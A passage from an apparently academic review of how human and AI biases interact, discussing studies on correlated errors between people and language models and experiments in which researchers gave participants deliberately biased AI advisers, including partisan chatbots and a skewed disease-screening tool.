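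The correlation of 0.22 is easier to believe. A survey experiment's result is an average over many respondents, so chance affects it less, and the human forecasts had a plausible mean squared error of 0.0104. The estimate is still imprecise. If the 43 experiments supplied one error each, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.48.

On these experiments, the contrarian prompt turned the correlation negative, which happened in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task that Byun and Wilder tried. It made GPT-5-mini's own forecasts worse but more useful to combine with the human forecasts. The human forecasts alone, after rescaling, had a mean squared error of 0.00524. Adding the ordinary model forecasts lowered it to 0.00510, and adding the contrarian ones instead lowered it to 0.00490, a reduction of about 6%. The gain is small because the people were much better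 forecasters than the model.

A user who has learned how far to trust a model on one topic may have to learn it again on another, because the model's record of errors may not carry over. Byun and Wilder fitted a formula for combining human and model forecasts on all topics but one, then applied it to the topic they had left out. For experiments on framing, its error was 12.3 thousandths, close to the 12.0 of a formula fitted on framing itself. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, its error was 2.9 thousandths, about six times the 0.5 of a formula fitted on that topic. The model's forecasts, the human forecasts or the relationship between them must have been different for immigration than for the other topics.

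### One-word changes that trip people and models alike

When asked whether a bowl of soup on a table gets warmer or colder after someone turns on the stove, people and language models often answer "warmer", though the soup gets colder. Both answer correctly when the soup is on the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, put questions like this to 142 people and 46 models. Each question offered two answers, and many of the questions differed by a single word.

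Some of the words that affected people's answers should have made no difference. When the question was about coffee on a table, 79% of people correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was about stew. A second group of 70 people saw some questions twice, and their accuracy on the two attempts correlated at 0.60. So a good part of the error was bias, which a person repeats, rather than noise.

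Gemma-4-12b, a small open model, came closest to the human pattern of difficulty. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the questions into 22 groups by topic and format, and across these groups the model's results correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. That figure overstates the resemblance because it comes from the best match among dozens of models and because averaging over a group hides which individual questions were answered wrongly. In a second set of questions, built to differ only in an irrelevant word, the correlation across individual questions was 0.40. Even a correlation of this size matters for advice, because whenever the person and the model are both wrong on a two-answer question, the model's advice confirms the person's mistake.

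To find out why Gemma-4-12b resembled people, Studdiford and Lupyan looked at its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads affected the answer according to incidental content, such as whether a painting or a mountain was north of someone. Others responded to the relation itself, such as north or south. Switching off the first kind quickly made the model less like people, while switching off the second kind affected the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. So the resemblance depends on the heads that respond to incidental content. An experiment on a model can't show whether the human brain does something similar.

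The most accurate models were less aligned with the human pattern because they avoided mistakes that people often made. GPT-5.2 answered 87% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 90%, compared with 71% for people. Someone who thinks the soup gets warmer would probably get the same answer from Gemma-4-12b, which was 61% accurate, but GPT-5.2 would be more likely to correct them.

### The same kind of mistake on different problems

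In the ARC puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of more than 1,700 people on these puzzles with those of two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort, making four model configurations in total.

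LeGris and colleagues tried to reconstruct a rule that could have produced each wrong grid, since the grid alone doesn't show how the solver reached it. They started from a short program for the correct rule, had a language model edit a few lines, and kept the edited program only if it reproduced the wrong grid exactly. They found a matching program for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the models' errors, depending on the configuration.

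The most common mistake for both people and models was tying the rule to the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the odd shape out red and the rest blue. Many people instead coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. These mistakes made up 45% of the human errors that the method could explain, and between 43% and 64% of the models'.

But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, human success rates correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 with those of each model configuration, while the configurations correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four configurations are the same model at different effort levels, so some of the high correlations are expected. Chance variation in the success rates also lowers all of these correlations somewhat. The gap still suggests that a person and a model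 would disagree on many of the puzzles that at least one of them gets wrong.

When people and models failed on the same puzzle, the errors of the more accurate model configurations looked more like human errors. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human from machine errors by the edits that produced them, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The classifiers scored 0.58 to 0.61 on Qwen3.5-27B, which solved 81% of the puzzles, and 0.68 to 0.77 on GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, which solved 25% and 51%. A more capable model may therefore make fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes may be harder for a person to recognise because they are more like human ones.

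People and models differ much more in their memory errors. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat a list of about seven digits on average. All nine models repeated lists of 20 without a mistake and did almost perfectly on the other tasks. If a person forgets a symptom from the first page of a case file, a model with the same file could probably supply it. But the tasks used short material, so they don't show how well models remember a long hospital record.

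Wang and colleagues then told the models to answer as a person with limited memory would. This rarely made the models perform like people, and when they did make mistakes, they made a different kind. Of the models' wrong lists of digits, 87% had the right length, compared with 55% of people's. Models typically repeated the whole list but changed one or two digits in the middle. People more often lost or added digits, and once they got one digit wrong, they got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the models.

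Judging research ideas takes more taste than memory tasks or puzzles do, and it has no answer key. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, collected 120 short pitches based on published management papers and removed the methods, results and names. Experts and models then guessed which of four tiers of journal each paper had appeared in, from "exceptional" to "limited". Random guessing would get 25% right. The 48 experts, all journal editors or editorial board members, averaged 36%. Eleven leading models of March 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 31%.

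Those two scores are close, but the experts' errors contained a lot of noise, while the models' contained a lot of bias. The experts disagreed with one another about almost every pitch, and their agreement on the exact tier was 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models tended to give favourable ratings. Six of the 11 put no pitches in the lowest tier, although 30 of the 120 belonged there, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in the second-highest tier.

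Noise and bias need different remedies. When Gong and colleagues took a majority vote among the experts who had rated each pitch, accuracy rose to 42% on the pitches where the vote had a clear winner. A vote among models that never use the lowest tier would never produce that rating. Advice from such a model would pull a harsh editor towards the right answer and a lenient one further from it.

Gong and colleagues attribute the leniency to training on human approval. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same models before and after that training. They showed that different training removes the leniency. A small model, Qwen3-4B, reached 59% after they trained it on thousands of other pitches labelled with their journal's tier. But tier is only a stand-in for quality. A model that learns to predict where papers appear also learns any prejudices the journals have, and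 this test would count those as correct.

### A second model as a check

Checking a model's answer with a second model helps less the more often the two make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions for more than 350 models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.2. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

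Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each and gets 200 wrong. A second model with the same accuracy checks it, and the user looks again whenever the two disagree. If their errors were unrelated, the second model would also be wrong on about 40 of the 200 and would pick the same wrong option on about 13, so the check would miss only those 13 errors. If the second model is wrong on 100 of the 200, and picks the same wrong option as often as models on Helm do when both are wrong, the check misses 60.

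Buying the second model from another company doesn't reliably prevent shared mistakes. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. In their analysis of Helm, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement rising from about 60% to about 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, however, higher accuracy raised agreement by only about 5 points, compared with about 7 for a shared developer and 8 for a shared architecture.

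The link between accuracy and shared errors may partly reflect which questions accurate models get wrong. They get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors fall on misleading questions and on any questions where the official answer is wrong. When the official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are both marked wrong. But a user who relies on accurate models still faces the misleading questions, where a second model is likely to agree with the first.

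Kim and colleagues showed the practical effect by using one model's answers to mark other models. The marking model scored less accurate models too high because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. It scored more accurate models too low because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself.

In the same paper, Kim and colleagues had 20 models do a task closer to a real decision, rating how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They also rated 450 of the pairs by hand, and defined each model's error as its rating minus the human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation comes from the human rating, much as some came from luck in the forecasts. If the human rater was too harsh on a candidate, both models will appear too generous.

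A person usually gives a more independent second opinion on a model's answer than another model does. In the puzzles, people's results correlated less with any model's than the models' did with each other. Steyvers and colleagues found the same for older image-recognition models. In an oversight study of 3,957 items, the correlation (φ) was 0.41 between a person and a model and 0.60 between two models. If each judge is right 65% of the time, at least one of the two is right on about 78% of items for a person and a model, and about 74% for two models. Those percentages are the highest accuracy a pair could reach by choosing between their answers. The advantage applies to people who judge before seeing the model's answer.

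### Do newer models amplify human bias more?

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji claim that language models amplify human bias, and that each new generation amplifies it more. If this held for every bias, switching to a newer model would make human and model biases more likely to compound, even if the user's own biases stayed the same.

The claim that models amplify human biases is credible on its own. In an experiment described in the next section, a network trained on slightly biased human labels exaggerated the bias. Gemma-4-12b was also more sensitive than people to the irrelevant words in Studdiford and Lupyan's questions.

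The upward trend is harder to accept as a general rule. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 avoided many of the errors that Gemma-4-12b shared with people. In the puzzles, too, the more accurate configurations oversimplified less. The programs behind GPT-OSS-120B's errors were 29% shorter than comparison programs at low effort and 19% shorter at high effort. For Qwen3.5-27B, they were 12% shorter. These results suggest the opposite trend, although they compare more and less capable systems rather than successive generations of one model.

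Training can reward a model for finding the correct answers to the soup and puzzle questions, but research pitches have no such answers, and a newer model did no better on them. When Gong and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in May 2026, it put all 120 management pitches in the two middle tiers and got about 27% right, below the 31% average of the March models. This result shows a lack of improvement, which is a weaker finding than the growing bias that Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji describe. Their claim is most plausible for judgements that nobody can mark as right or wrong, such as how competent a stranger seems. Testing it on those judgements would require asking people and successive models identical questions, because the effect of a changed question or prompt could otherwise be mistaken for a change in bias.

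## Experiments that give people a biased adviser

Researchers study how biased advice affects people's decisions by building an adviser with a known bias, giving people its advice and measuring how much their answers change. They also vary the adviser at random, so they can attribute differences in people's answers to the advice rather than to the kind of person who would choose it.

### A network that exaggerated its labellers' bias

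Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of such experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first step, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces came from a set of 50 images that blend gradually from a sad expression to a happy one, so every array had a correct answer, and exactly half were more sad. People answered "more sad" for 53% of the arrays, a bias of 3 percentage points. The share was 57% in the first quarter of the trials and 52% after that.

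Glickman and Sharot then trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, on those 5,000 arrays and people's answers. The network classified 65% of 300 new arrays as "more sad" when only half were, a bias of 15 percentage points compared with 3 in the human answers.

To find out why, they retrained the same network on different labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | Bias of labels | Network's accuracy | Network's bias |
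|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| Correct, but with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random, but with 53% "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The network had almost no bias when trained on correct labels, so its design didn't cause the bias. The other three sets of labels all had a bias of 3 points but different amounts of noise, and the network exaggerated the bias more when the labels were noisier.

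This happens because training rewards the network for matching the labels, and it matches the most by giving each array the label that is more common for similar arrays. If people label slightly happy arrays "more sad" 52% of the time, the network does best by labelling all of them "more sad", which turns a 52% tendency into 100%. Careless labelling leaves more arrays close to an even split than careful labelling does. With random labels, every array was close to even, and the network classified all of them as more sad.

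The network was also slightly more accurate than the people it learned from (66% against 63%). These accuracies and the two biases imply that the network recognised about 81% of the sad arrays and 51% of the happy ones, while people recognised about 66% and 60%. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have picked the network.

### What the network did to new participants

Another 50 people judged 150 arrays alone, answering "more sad" for 49.9%. They then judged 300 more with the network as adviser. For each array, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. They changed it in 33% of the trials where the network's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% of those where it matched. In a separate experiment, people who could revise their answers without an adviser changed 4% of them.

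Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in people's first answers, given before they saw the network's output for that array. The share of these answers that were "more sad" rose to 56% over the 300 trials, and to 61% in the last 50. People had begun to show the network's bias in their own judgments. The experiment didn't test whether this lasts once the network is gone, a question that Vicente and Matute studied.

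The joint decisions were probably a little more biased than people's first answers. If people switched equally often in both directions, their final answers would have been "more sad" about 59% of the time, compared with 50% when they worked alone. That is compounding in the ordinary sense but not in the stronger sense, because even in the last 50 trials people's first answers were less biased than the network's. The bias in those first answers stayed between people's original bias and the network's, as the averaging model predicts.

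These participants had hardly any bias of their own left when the network appeared. They had begun at 52% and settled at about 49% with practice, as the original labellers had largely done. The network therefore gave them an exaggerated form of a bias that other people had mostly lost, rather than amplifying one they still had. Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but the experiment tests only one round of it. Nobody trained a second network on the new participants' answers to see whether it would be more biased.

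### The same chain with human advisers and false labels

Glickman and Sharot tested whether any slightly biased adviser would have had this effect by replacing the network with people. Fifty participants studied 100 arrays alongside the first group's answers and then judged ten new arrays alone. They answered "more sad" for 55% of the new arrays, which was not statistically different from the first group's rate. When another 50 people received these answers as advice, their own first answers hardly changed.

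But the human advisers were less biased than the network, and participants knew that these advisers were human. Two more groups of 50 therefore got false information about who was advising them.

| Source of the advice | What people were told | Switched when the advice disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
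| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points (no clear change) |

What people were told about the source of the advice had a large effect on whether they switched to the adviser's answer. When told it came from an AI, they switched in about a third of disagreements, even if the answers actually came from humans. The bias that developed in people's first answers depended more on the adviser's answers than on the label. The label affected only how fast that bias built up, and the evidence for this effect is weaker.

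The group that saw human answers but believed they came from an AI answered "more sad" 49% of the time in the first block with advice and 54.6% in the last. The final figure almost exactly matches the rate among the people whose answers they saw. A bias of 5 points is apparently enough to spread if people believe it comes from a machine.

Glickman and Sharot suggest that people learned more from the network because its answers were less noisy than human ones. That may be right, but the network was also about three times as biased as the human advisers, and this design can't separate the effects of noise and bias. Adding an equally biased but noisier network would have helped distinguish them.

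### Moving dots: biased without being less accurate

In the next experiment, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. Glickman and Sharot wrote three simple programs to advise them. One was always correct, one was 25 points too high on average, and the third made errors that were as large on average as the second's but went in both directions. Participants worked with each program for 30 trials, in varying order. On each trial, they gave their own estimate, chose how much weight the program should get in the joint answer, and only then saw the program's estimate.

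People's own estimates were 0.6 points too high when they worked alone, 2.7 points too high with the biased program, and a little over 1 point too high with either of the others. The program's 25-point bias therefore raised people's estimates by about 2 points. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with the biased program for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about one point per block.

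The average size of participants' errors barely changed, from 15.0 points when they worked alone to 14.7 with the biased program, a difference well within chance. Anyone who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the biased program was harmless. The accurate program reduced the average error to 13.5 points, with a larger gain in a longer follow-up, mostly by making people's answers less noisy. Because the participants had no clear bias to cancel, this improvement isn't evidence of cancellation.

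Participants thought that the accurate program had influenced them most and that the biased one had influenced them no more than the noisy one. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the accurate and biased programs had equally strong effects, and conclude that people underestimated the biased program's influence. This conclusion is less certain than the others because it requires comparing a shift in bias with a gain in accuracy, which have no natural common unit. One of their two methods also divides by people's baseline bias, which was close to zero.

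### Pictures of financial managers

The last main experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Glickman and Sharot used it to generate 100 headshots of a financial manager, and 85 showed White men. Before and after seeing such pictures, 50 people looked at sets of six photographs (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before and 38% after. In a control group that saw fractals (abstract patterns) instead, the rate went from 28% to 27%.

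The pictures clearly changed people's answers, but it is harder to say whether they made those answers less accurate, because the task has no correct answers to check against. Men of all races hold 44% of these jobs in the United States, so 38% isn't obviously further from reality than 32%. Showing the control group fractals is also a weakness, because looking at 300 pictures of managers and then answering the same question again might change people's answers for other reasons, such as guessing what the experiment was about. A demographically balanced set of managers would have been a better control.

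### Disease screening with skewed training data

The dengue example in the earlier sections is based on an experiment. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in the United Kingdom to decide from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. The instructions described the cold as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with six locally acquired cases in Europe. Each person judged 60 patients with help from a tool trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, and 60 with help from one whose training cases were about 90% dengue. They gave a diagnosis before and after each piece of advice.

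Both tools were right about exactly half of the patients shown. Von Felten and colleagues arranged this so that the tools would differ in the kind of mistakes they made, not the number.

Their regression gives the odds of a dengue diagnosis relative to a cold. Multiplying out the published odds ratios, with the trial number held fixed, gives these figures:

| Tool | Before advice | After advice |
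|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Unbalanced | 0.70 | 1.10 |

With the balanced tool, people went from 63 dengue diagnoses for every 100 colds to 50. With the unbalanced tool, they went from 70 to 110, so they ended up diagnosing dengue, which is very rare, more often than the cold, the most common disease. The balanced tool also helped with influenza, which people had been diagnosing about as often as the cold. As people worked through the patients, dengue also became more frequent among their first diagnoses with the unbalanced tool and less frequent with the balanced one. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as biased advice worsening base rate neglect and balanced advice easing it, so the study offers evidence of both compounding and cancellation.

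The shift after advice is large, and it remains when the trial number is left out of the analysis. The drift in first diagnoses is less certain. Von Felten and colleagues added the trial number after registering their plan, and they label all the hypotheses about bias as exploratory. The regression also treats about 11,000 diagnoses as independent, although only 46 people made them and one person's diagnoses tend to be alike. This makes the results look more precise than they are. For the drift towards dengue, the paper reports a z-score of 2.44 and a p-value of 0.003, but that z-score would normally give a p-value of about 0.015.

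Von Felten and colleagues' measure of bias is also open to question. They inferred base rate neglect by comparing how often people chose each disease with how common it is in the population. But they describe the balanced set as evenly distributed across the diseases, so someone who diagnosed every patient in it correctly would have chosen dengue as often as the cold and would have appeared to ignore the base rates completely. This objection doesn't affect the contrast between the tools, but it weakens the claim that the balanced tool brought people closer to the truth, because fewer dengue diagnoses may also mean more missed cases.

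In the reliance analysis, which von Felten and colleagues did plan in advance, people whose first diagnosis was wrong took the balanced tool's correct advice 55% of the time, but the unbalanced tool's only 12% of the time. They seem to have noticed a problem with the unbalanced tool and mostly stopped following its advice. Yet when their first diagnosis was right and the unbalanced tool was wrong, people failed to keep their own answer 25% of the time. They ended up closer to the tool's bias despite distrusting it, because they still sometimes followed it in the wrong cases.

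### Partisan chatbots

Political opinions are a harder test, since people hold them more firmly than judgments about dots. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats chat with GPT-3.5-turbo. Instructions that participants didn't know about gave the model a liberal lean, a conservative lean or neither.

In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, veterans, education and welfare. They proposed a budget, got the model's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final version. Democrats who talked to the conservative model moved 8.5 percentage points of the budget to public safety and veterans, mostly from education. Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved 8.4 points the other way.

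The evidence that a like-minded model reinforces people's leanings is more consistent than the evidence that an opposing one offsets them. Fisher and colleagues compared each with a neutral model in eight cases (four budget areas for each party). The difference was significant at the 5% level in all eight cases for the like-minded model, but in only four for the opposing one. One explanation is that the neutral model was already drawing both parties towards the middle, in which case some of the 8.5 points would have moved even with neutral advice.

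Even a real shift against someone's leaning may not cancel it, because the shift can overshoot. Suppose Democrats start by giving 40% of the money to safety and veterans, Republicans start at 56%, and the midpoint of 48% counts as unbiased. A shift of 8.5 points takes the Democrats from 8 below the midpoint to half a point above it, nearly cancelling their bias. If the parties start at 46% and 50% instead, the same shift takes the Democrats from 2 below the midpoint to 6.5 above it. The midpoint is also only a convention, because a city budget has no correct answer.

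In the other task, participants gave their opinion of obscure policies, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), before and after asking the model about them. On policies that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift compared with Democrats who used the neutral model. The liberal model moved Republicans in the liberal direction. The conservative model didn't detectably move Republicans, perhaps because they already agreed with it. Few people have thought about these policies, and most participants began by asking the model what the policy was, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a chatbot could change someone's mind about abortion or gun control.

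A single biased model can therefore compound one person's bias and cancel another's. If everyone in a city used the conservative model, Republicans would move further from the centre, while Democrats would move towards it or past it. An average over all users would show a shift to the right, but it would not show that the model had corrected some people and made others more extreme.

Noticing the bias didn't seem to help. About 54% of those who had a partisan model recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between their shifts and other people's. They caution that the sample was small for this comparison, and people weren't randomly assigned to notice. Still, the result is plausible. The partisan models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as security in one case and fairness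 in another, so a user who recognised the bias could still not know what the model had left out.

Participants who said they knew more than most people about AI shifted less on some measures. Fisher and colleagues recommend AI education on this basis, but the finding is better treated as hypothesis-generating, which is how they also describe it.

### A forecasting assistant with bad instructions

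In all of these experiments, people moved towards the biased adviser. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. In the study, 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights on a given day, with help from a chatbot. One group used GPT-4-Turbo with instructions based on the habits of unusually accurate forecasters. A second group used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used an older, weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

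The badly instructed assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment was biased, although they call it "noisy". When they asked it for its own forecasts, all six were too high.

| Quantity | Biased assistant's own forecast | Users' error: control | Users' error: good instructions | Users' error: biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
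| Migrants arriving in Europe by sea | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers in a month | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The errors are in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Overall, users of the biased assistant had errors 28% smaller than the control group's, and users of the well-instructed one had errors 24% smaller, with no significant difference between the two. Without the Bitcoin question, which Schoenegger and colleagues singled out after seeing the data, errors were 41% smaller with the well-instructed assistant and 29% smaller with the biased one.

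This shows that a capable model with bad instructions was more useful than a weak model that wouldn't forecast. It doesn't show that biased advice is better than none, because everyone in the experiment had a chatbot. People seem to have used the biased assistant selectively. Its own forecast for flights was 46% too high, but its users were almost exactly right, so they can't simply have copied a number like that.

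We also can't conclude from the experiment that the bias failed to spread. Schoenegger and colleagues measured the size of people's errors but not their direction, so they could have missed a bias like the one in the moving-dots experiment, where people became biased with no change in the size of their errors. Participants also gave only a single number for each question, so we can't tell whether they had become overconfident. Finally, the analysis departed from the registered plan by trimming the most extreme 5% of errors at each end in every group. This was reasonable because a few wild answers would otherwise have dominated the averages, but it may also have removed the people whom the assistant misled most.

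### Planted biases and the biases of real models

Most of the biases in these experiments were very large. The dots program was off by 25 points, and nine in ten of the unbalanced tool's training cases were dengue. Even basic product testing would probably catch errors like these, so the biases that reach users should mostly be smaller.

A bias a tenth as large might do more than a tenth of the harm, because people seem to give less weight to more biased advice. Participants largely stopped taking the unbalanced screening tool's correct advice, presumably because it returned "dengue" so often. A tool that overdiagnosed dengue only slightly might keep their trust and pass on a larger share of its smaller bias. The results for human answers falsely labeled as AI fit this idea, since people picked up nearly all of a 5-point bias, but they come from one group of 50 people. An experiment that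 varied the size of the bias from barely detectable to absurd would settle the question better than another demonstration with a large one.

Planted biases are also unusually steady. The dots program was never too low, and the partisan models always favored the same side. A real model may be too generous on one topic and too harsh on another, as GPT-5-mini's uneven record across kinds of survey experiment suggests. People might learn less from a bias that keeps changing direction, and they would also find it harder to correct for.

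More important for compounding, researchers usually chose the adviser's bias without regard to the user's. Such experiments can show what happens when a Democrat talks to a conservative model, but not how often people in practice use a model that shares their bias. The face experiment comes closest to matching the two biases, because its network learned its bias from people doing the same task. However, the new participants had mostly lost that bias before they interacted with the network.

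Fisher and colleagues may have found a subtler bias by accident. On the policies that liberals usually support, their neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, so much that the liberal model had no further effect. The neutral model may have had a slight liberal lean that its instructions didn't remove, or people may simply have liked the policies more after learning about them. Researchers know which way an adviser leans when they plant the bias themselves, but to determine the lean of an ordinary model, they would first need an independent standard for a fair description of the policy.

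## Experiments on when the advice arrives

In most of the experiments with planted biases, people answered before they saw the advice. Many real tools show the advice first. For example, a radiologist opens a scan with the model's finding already beside it. People may anchor on whichever comes first, the advice or their own answer, and those who anchor on their own answer may dismiss the advice.

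The order wouldn't matter to a perfectly rational person, because the scan and the advice contain the same information whichever comes first. So if researchers randomly assign people to see the same material in different orders and the two groups reach different answers, at least one group is making a mistake, though the difference alone doesn't show which.

### Anchoring or sensible updating?

Moving an estimate towards a good adviser's is not a bias, but researchers sometimes count it as one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In a regression, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and the researchers conclude that the experts anchored on it. But they also describe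 a weight of 0.5 on independent advice as generally rational and report that people usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3, so by that standard the experts used advice better than most people do.

The regression may not show that the experts used the AI. Suppose the true percentages have a variance of 1 across images, and each of the three estimates (the expert's first, the AI's and the expert's second) adds an independent error with a variance of 0.2. Even if the expert ignored the AI completely, a regression of the expert's second estimate on the other two would give each a weight of 1/2.2, or about 0.45, because both carry information about the truth. The experts did become more accurate with the AI, which suggests that they used it, but the weight can't show how much. The same problem affects the paper's finding that wrong advice overturned a correct first answer in about 7% of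 cases, because some experts would have changed their minds after two weeks anyway.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw recommendations from two AI advisers and then gave a final forecast. The fitted weights averaged 0.35 on their own first forecast and 0.37 and 0.28 on the two recommendations. If all three were equally accurate and had independent errors, the best weight on each would be a third, so these averages don't suggest that people anchored on their own forecast or on the AI. When people saw only one recommendation, they gave it an average weight of 0.41 if it came from one of the AI advisers and 0.44 if it came from a human expert.

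To show anchoring, an experiment has to move people's answers with advice that deserves no weight, such as the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, with wrong advice that people had good reason to reject, or with a change in presentation that adds no information. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that incorrect support from a supposed AI system affected people's judgements of defendants. But a rational person who expects a system to be accurate will also sometimes accept its mistakes, so this effect alone does not show anchoring.

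### More time to disagree

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether extra time helps people reject wrong advice. They supposed that anchored people stop adjusting too soon because thinking takes effort. They measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI, because in their formula a higher exponent on the AI's output (β) makes agreement more likely.

In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts such as past failures and absences. After 15 practice cases, each person judged 36 students with an AI's prediction on the screen, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. For eight of the students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. People rejected these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected the other predictions about 10% of the time, however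 long they had.

The increase is statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points of extra disagreement per second.

Time could have this effect even on people who weren't anchored. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match. If that were true, the AI's prediction would count 5.7 to 1 in favour of its answer. A person who after 10 seconds had found evidence that counted 3 to 1 against that answer should follow the AI. If by 25 seconds the evidence counted 8 to 1 against it, they should reject the AI's answer. β is 1 at both times, and only the evidence has grown. Participants did trust the AI too much, because it was right about just 58% of the 36 students, but the experimenters had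 given them reason to expect 85%.

Agreement is also a crude measure because some people would have given the same answer without the AI, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. The first experiment had no group that worked without the AI, so it can't show how many people would have done so.

The second experiment, with 479 people, did have such a group. It also tested dividing limited time by the AI's confidence, with 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and 10 seconds for the rest. Rastogi and colleagues prove that giving as much time as possible to the low-confidence cases is the best policy if extra time raises joint accuracy on those cases and lowers it on the others. To make sure people knew something the AI didn't, they trained the AI without three of the ten facts. The AI alone was right 60% of the time.

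| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and its confidence low |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

On cases where the AI was wrong, people given 25 seconds to decide were right 61.8% of the time without its advice and 37.5% of the time with it. They gained about as much on cases where the AI was right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

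Extra time on its own did little. People who had 25 seconds for the low-confidence cases were right about 37.5% of those the AI got wrong, compared with 36.4% for people who had 17.5 seconds. Accuracy rose to 43.8% only when the screen also showed that the AI's confidence was low. But a rational person would give less weight to a prediction labelled low-confidence, so the improvement may come from better updating rather than weaker anchoring. No group saw the label without the extra time, so it is unclear whether the time contributed to the improvement.

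In the high-confidence cases, people who had only 10 seconds agreed with the AI 84% of the time, compared with 88% for people who had 17.5 seconds. If haste strengthened anchoring, the people with less time should have agreed more often. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the 10-second group had come to distrust the AI because its weakest predictions were the only ones they saw for long.

### Radiologists who answered first

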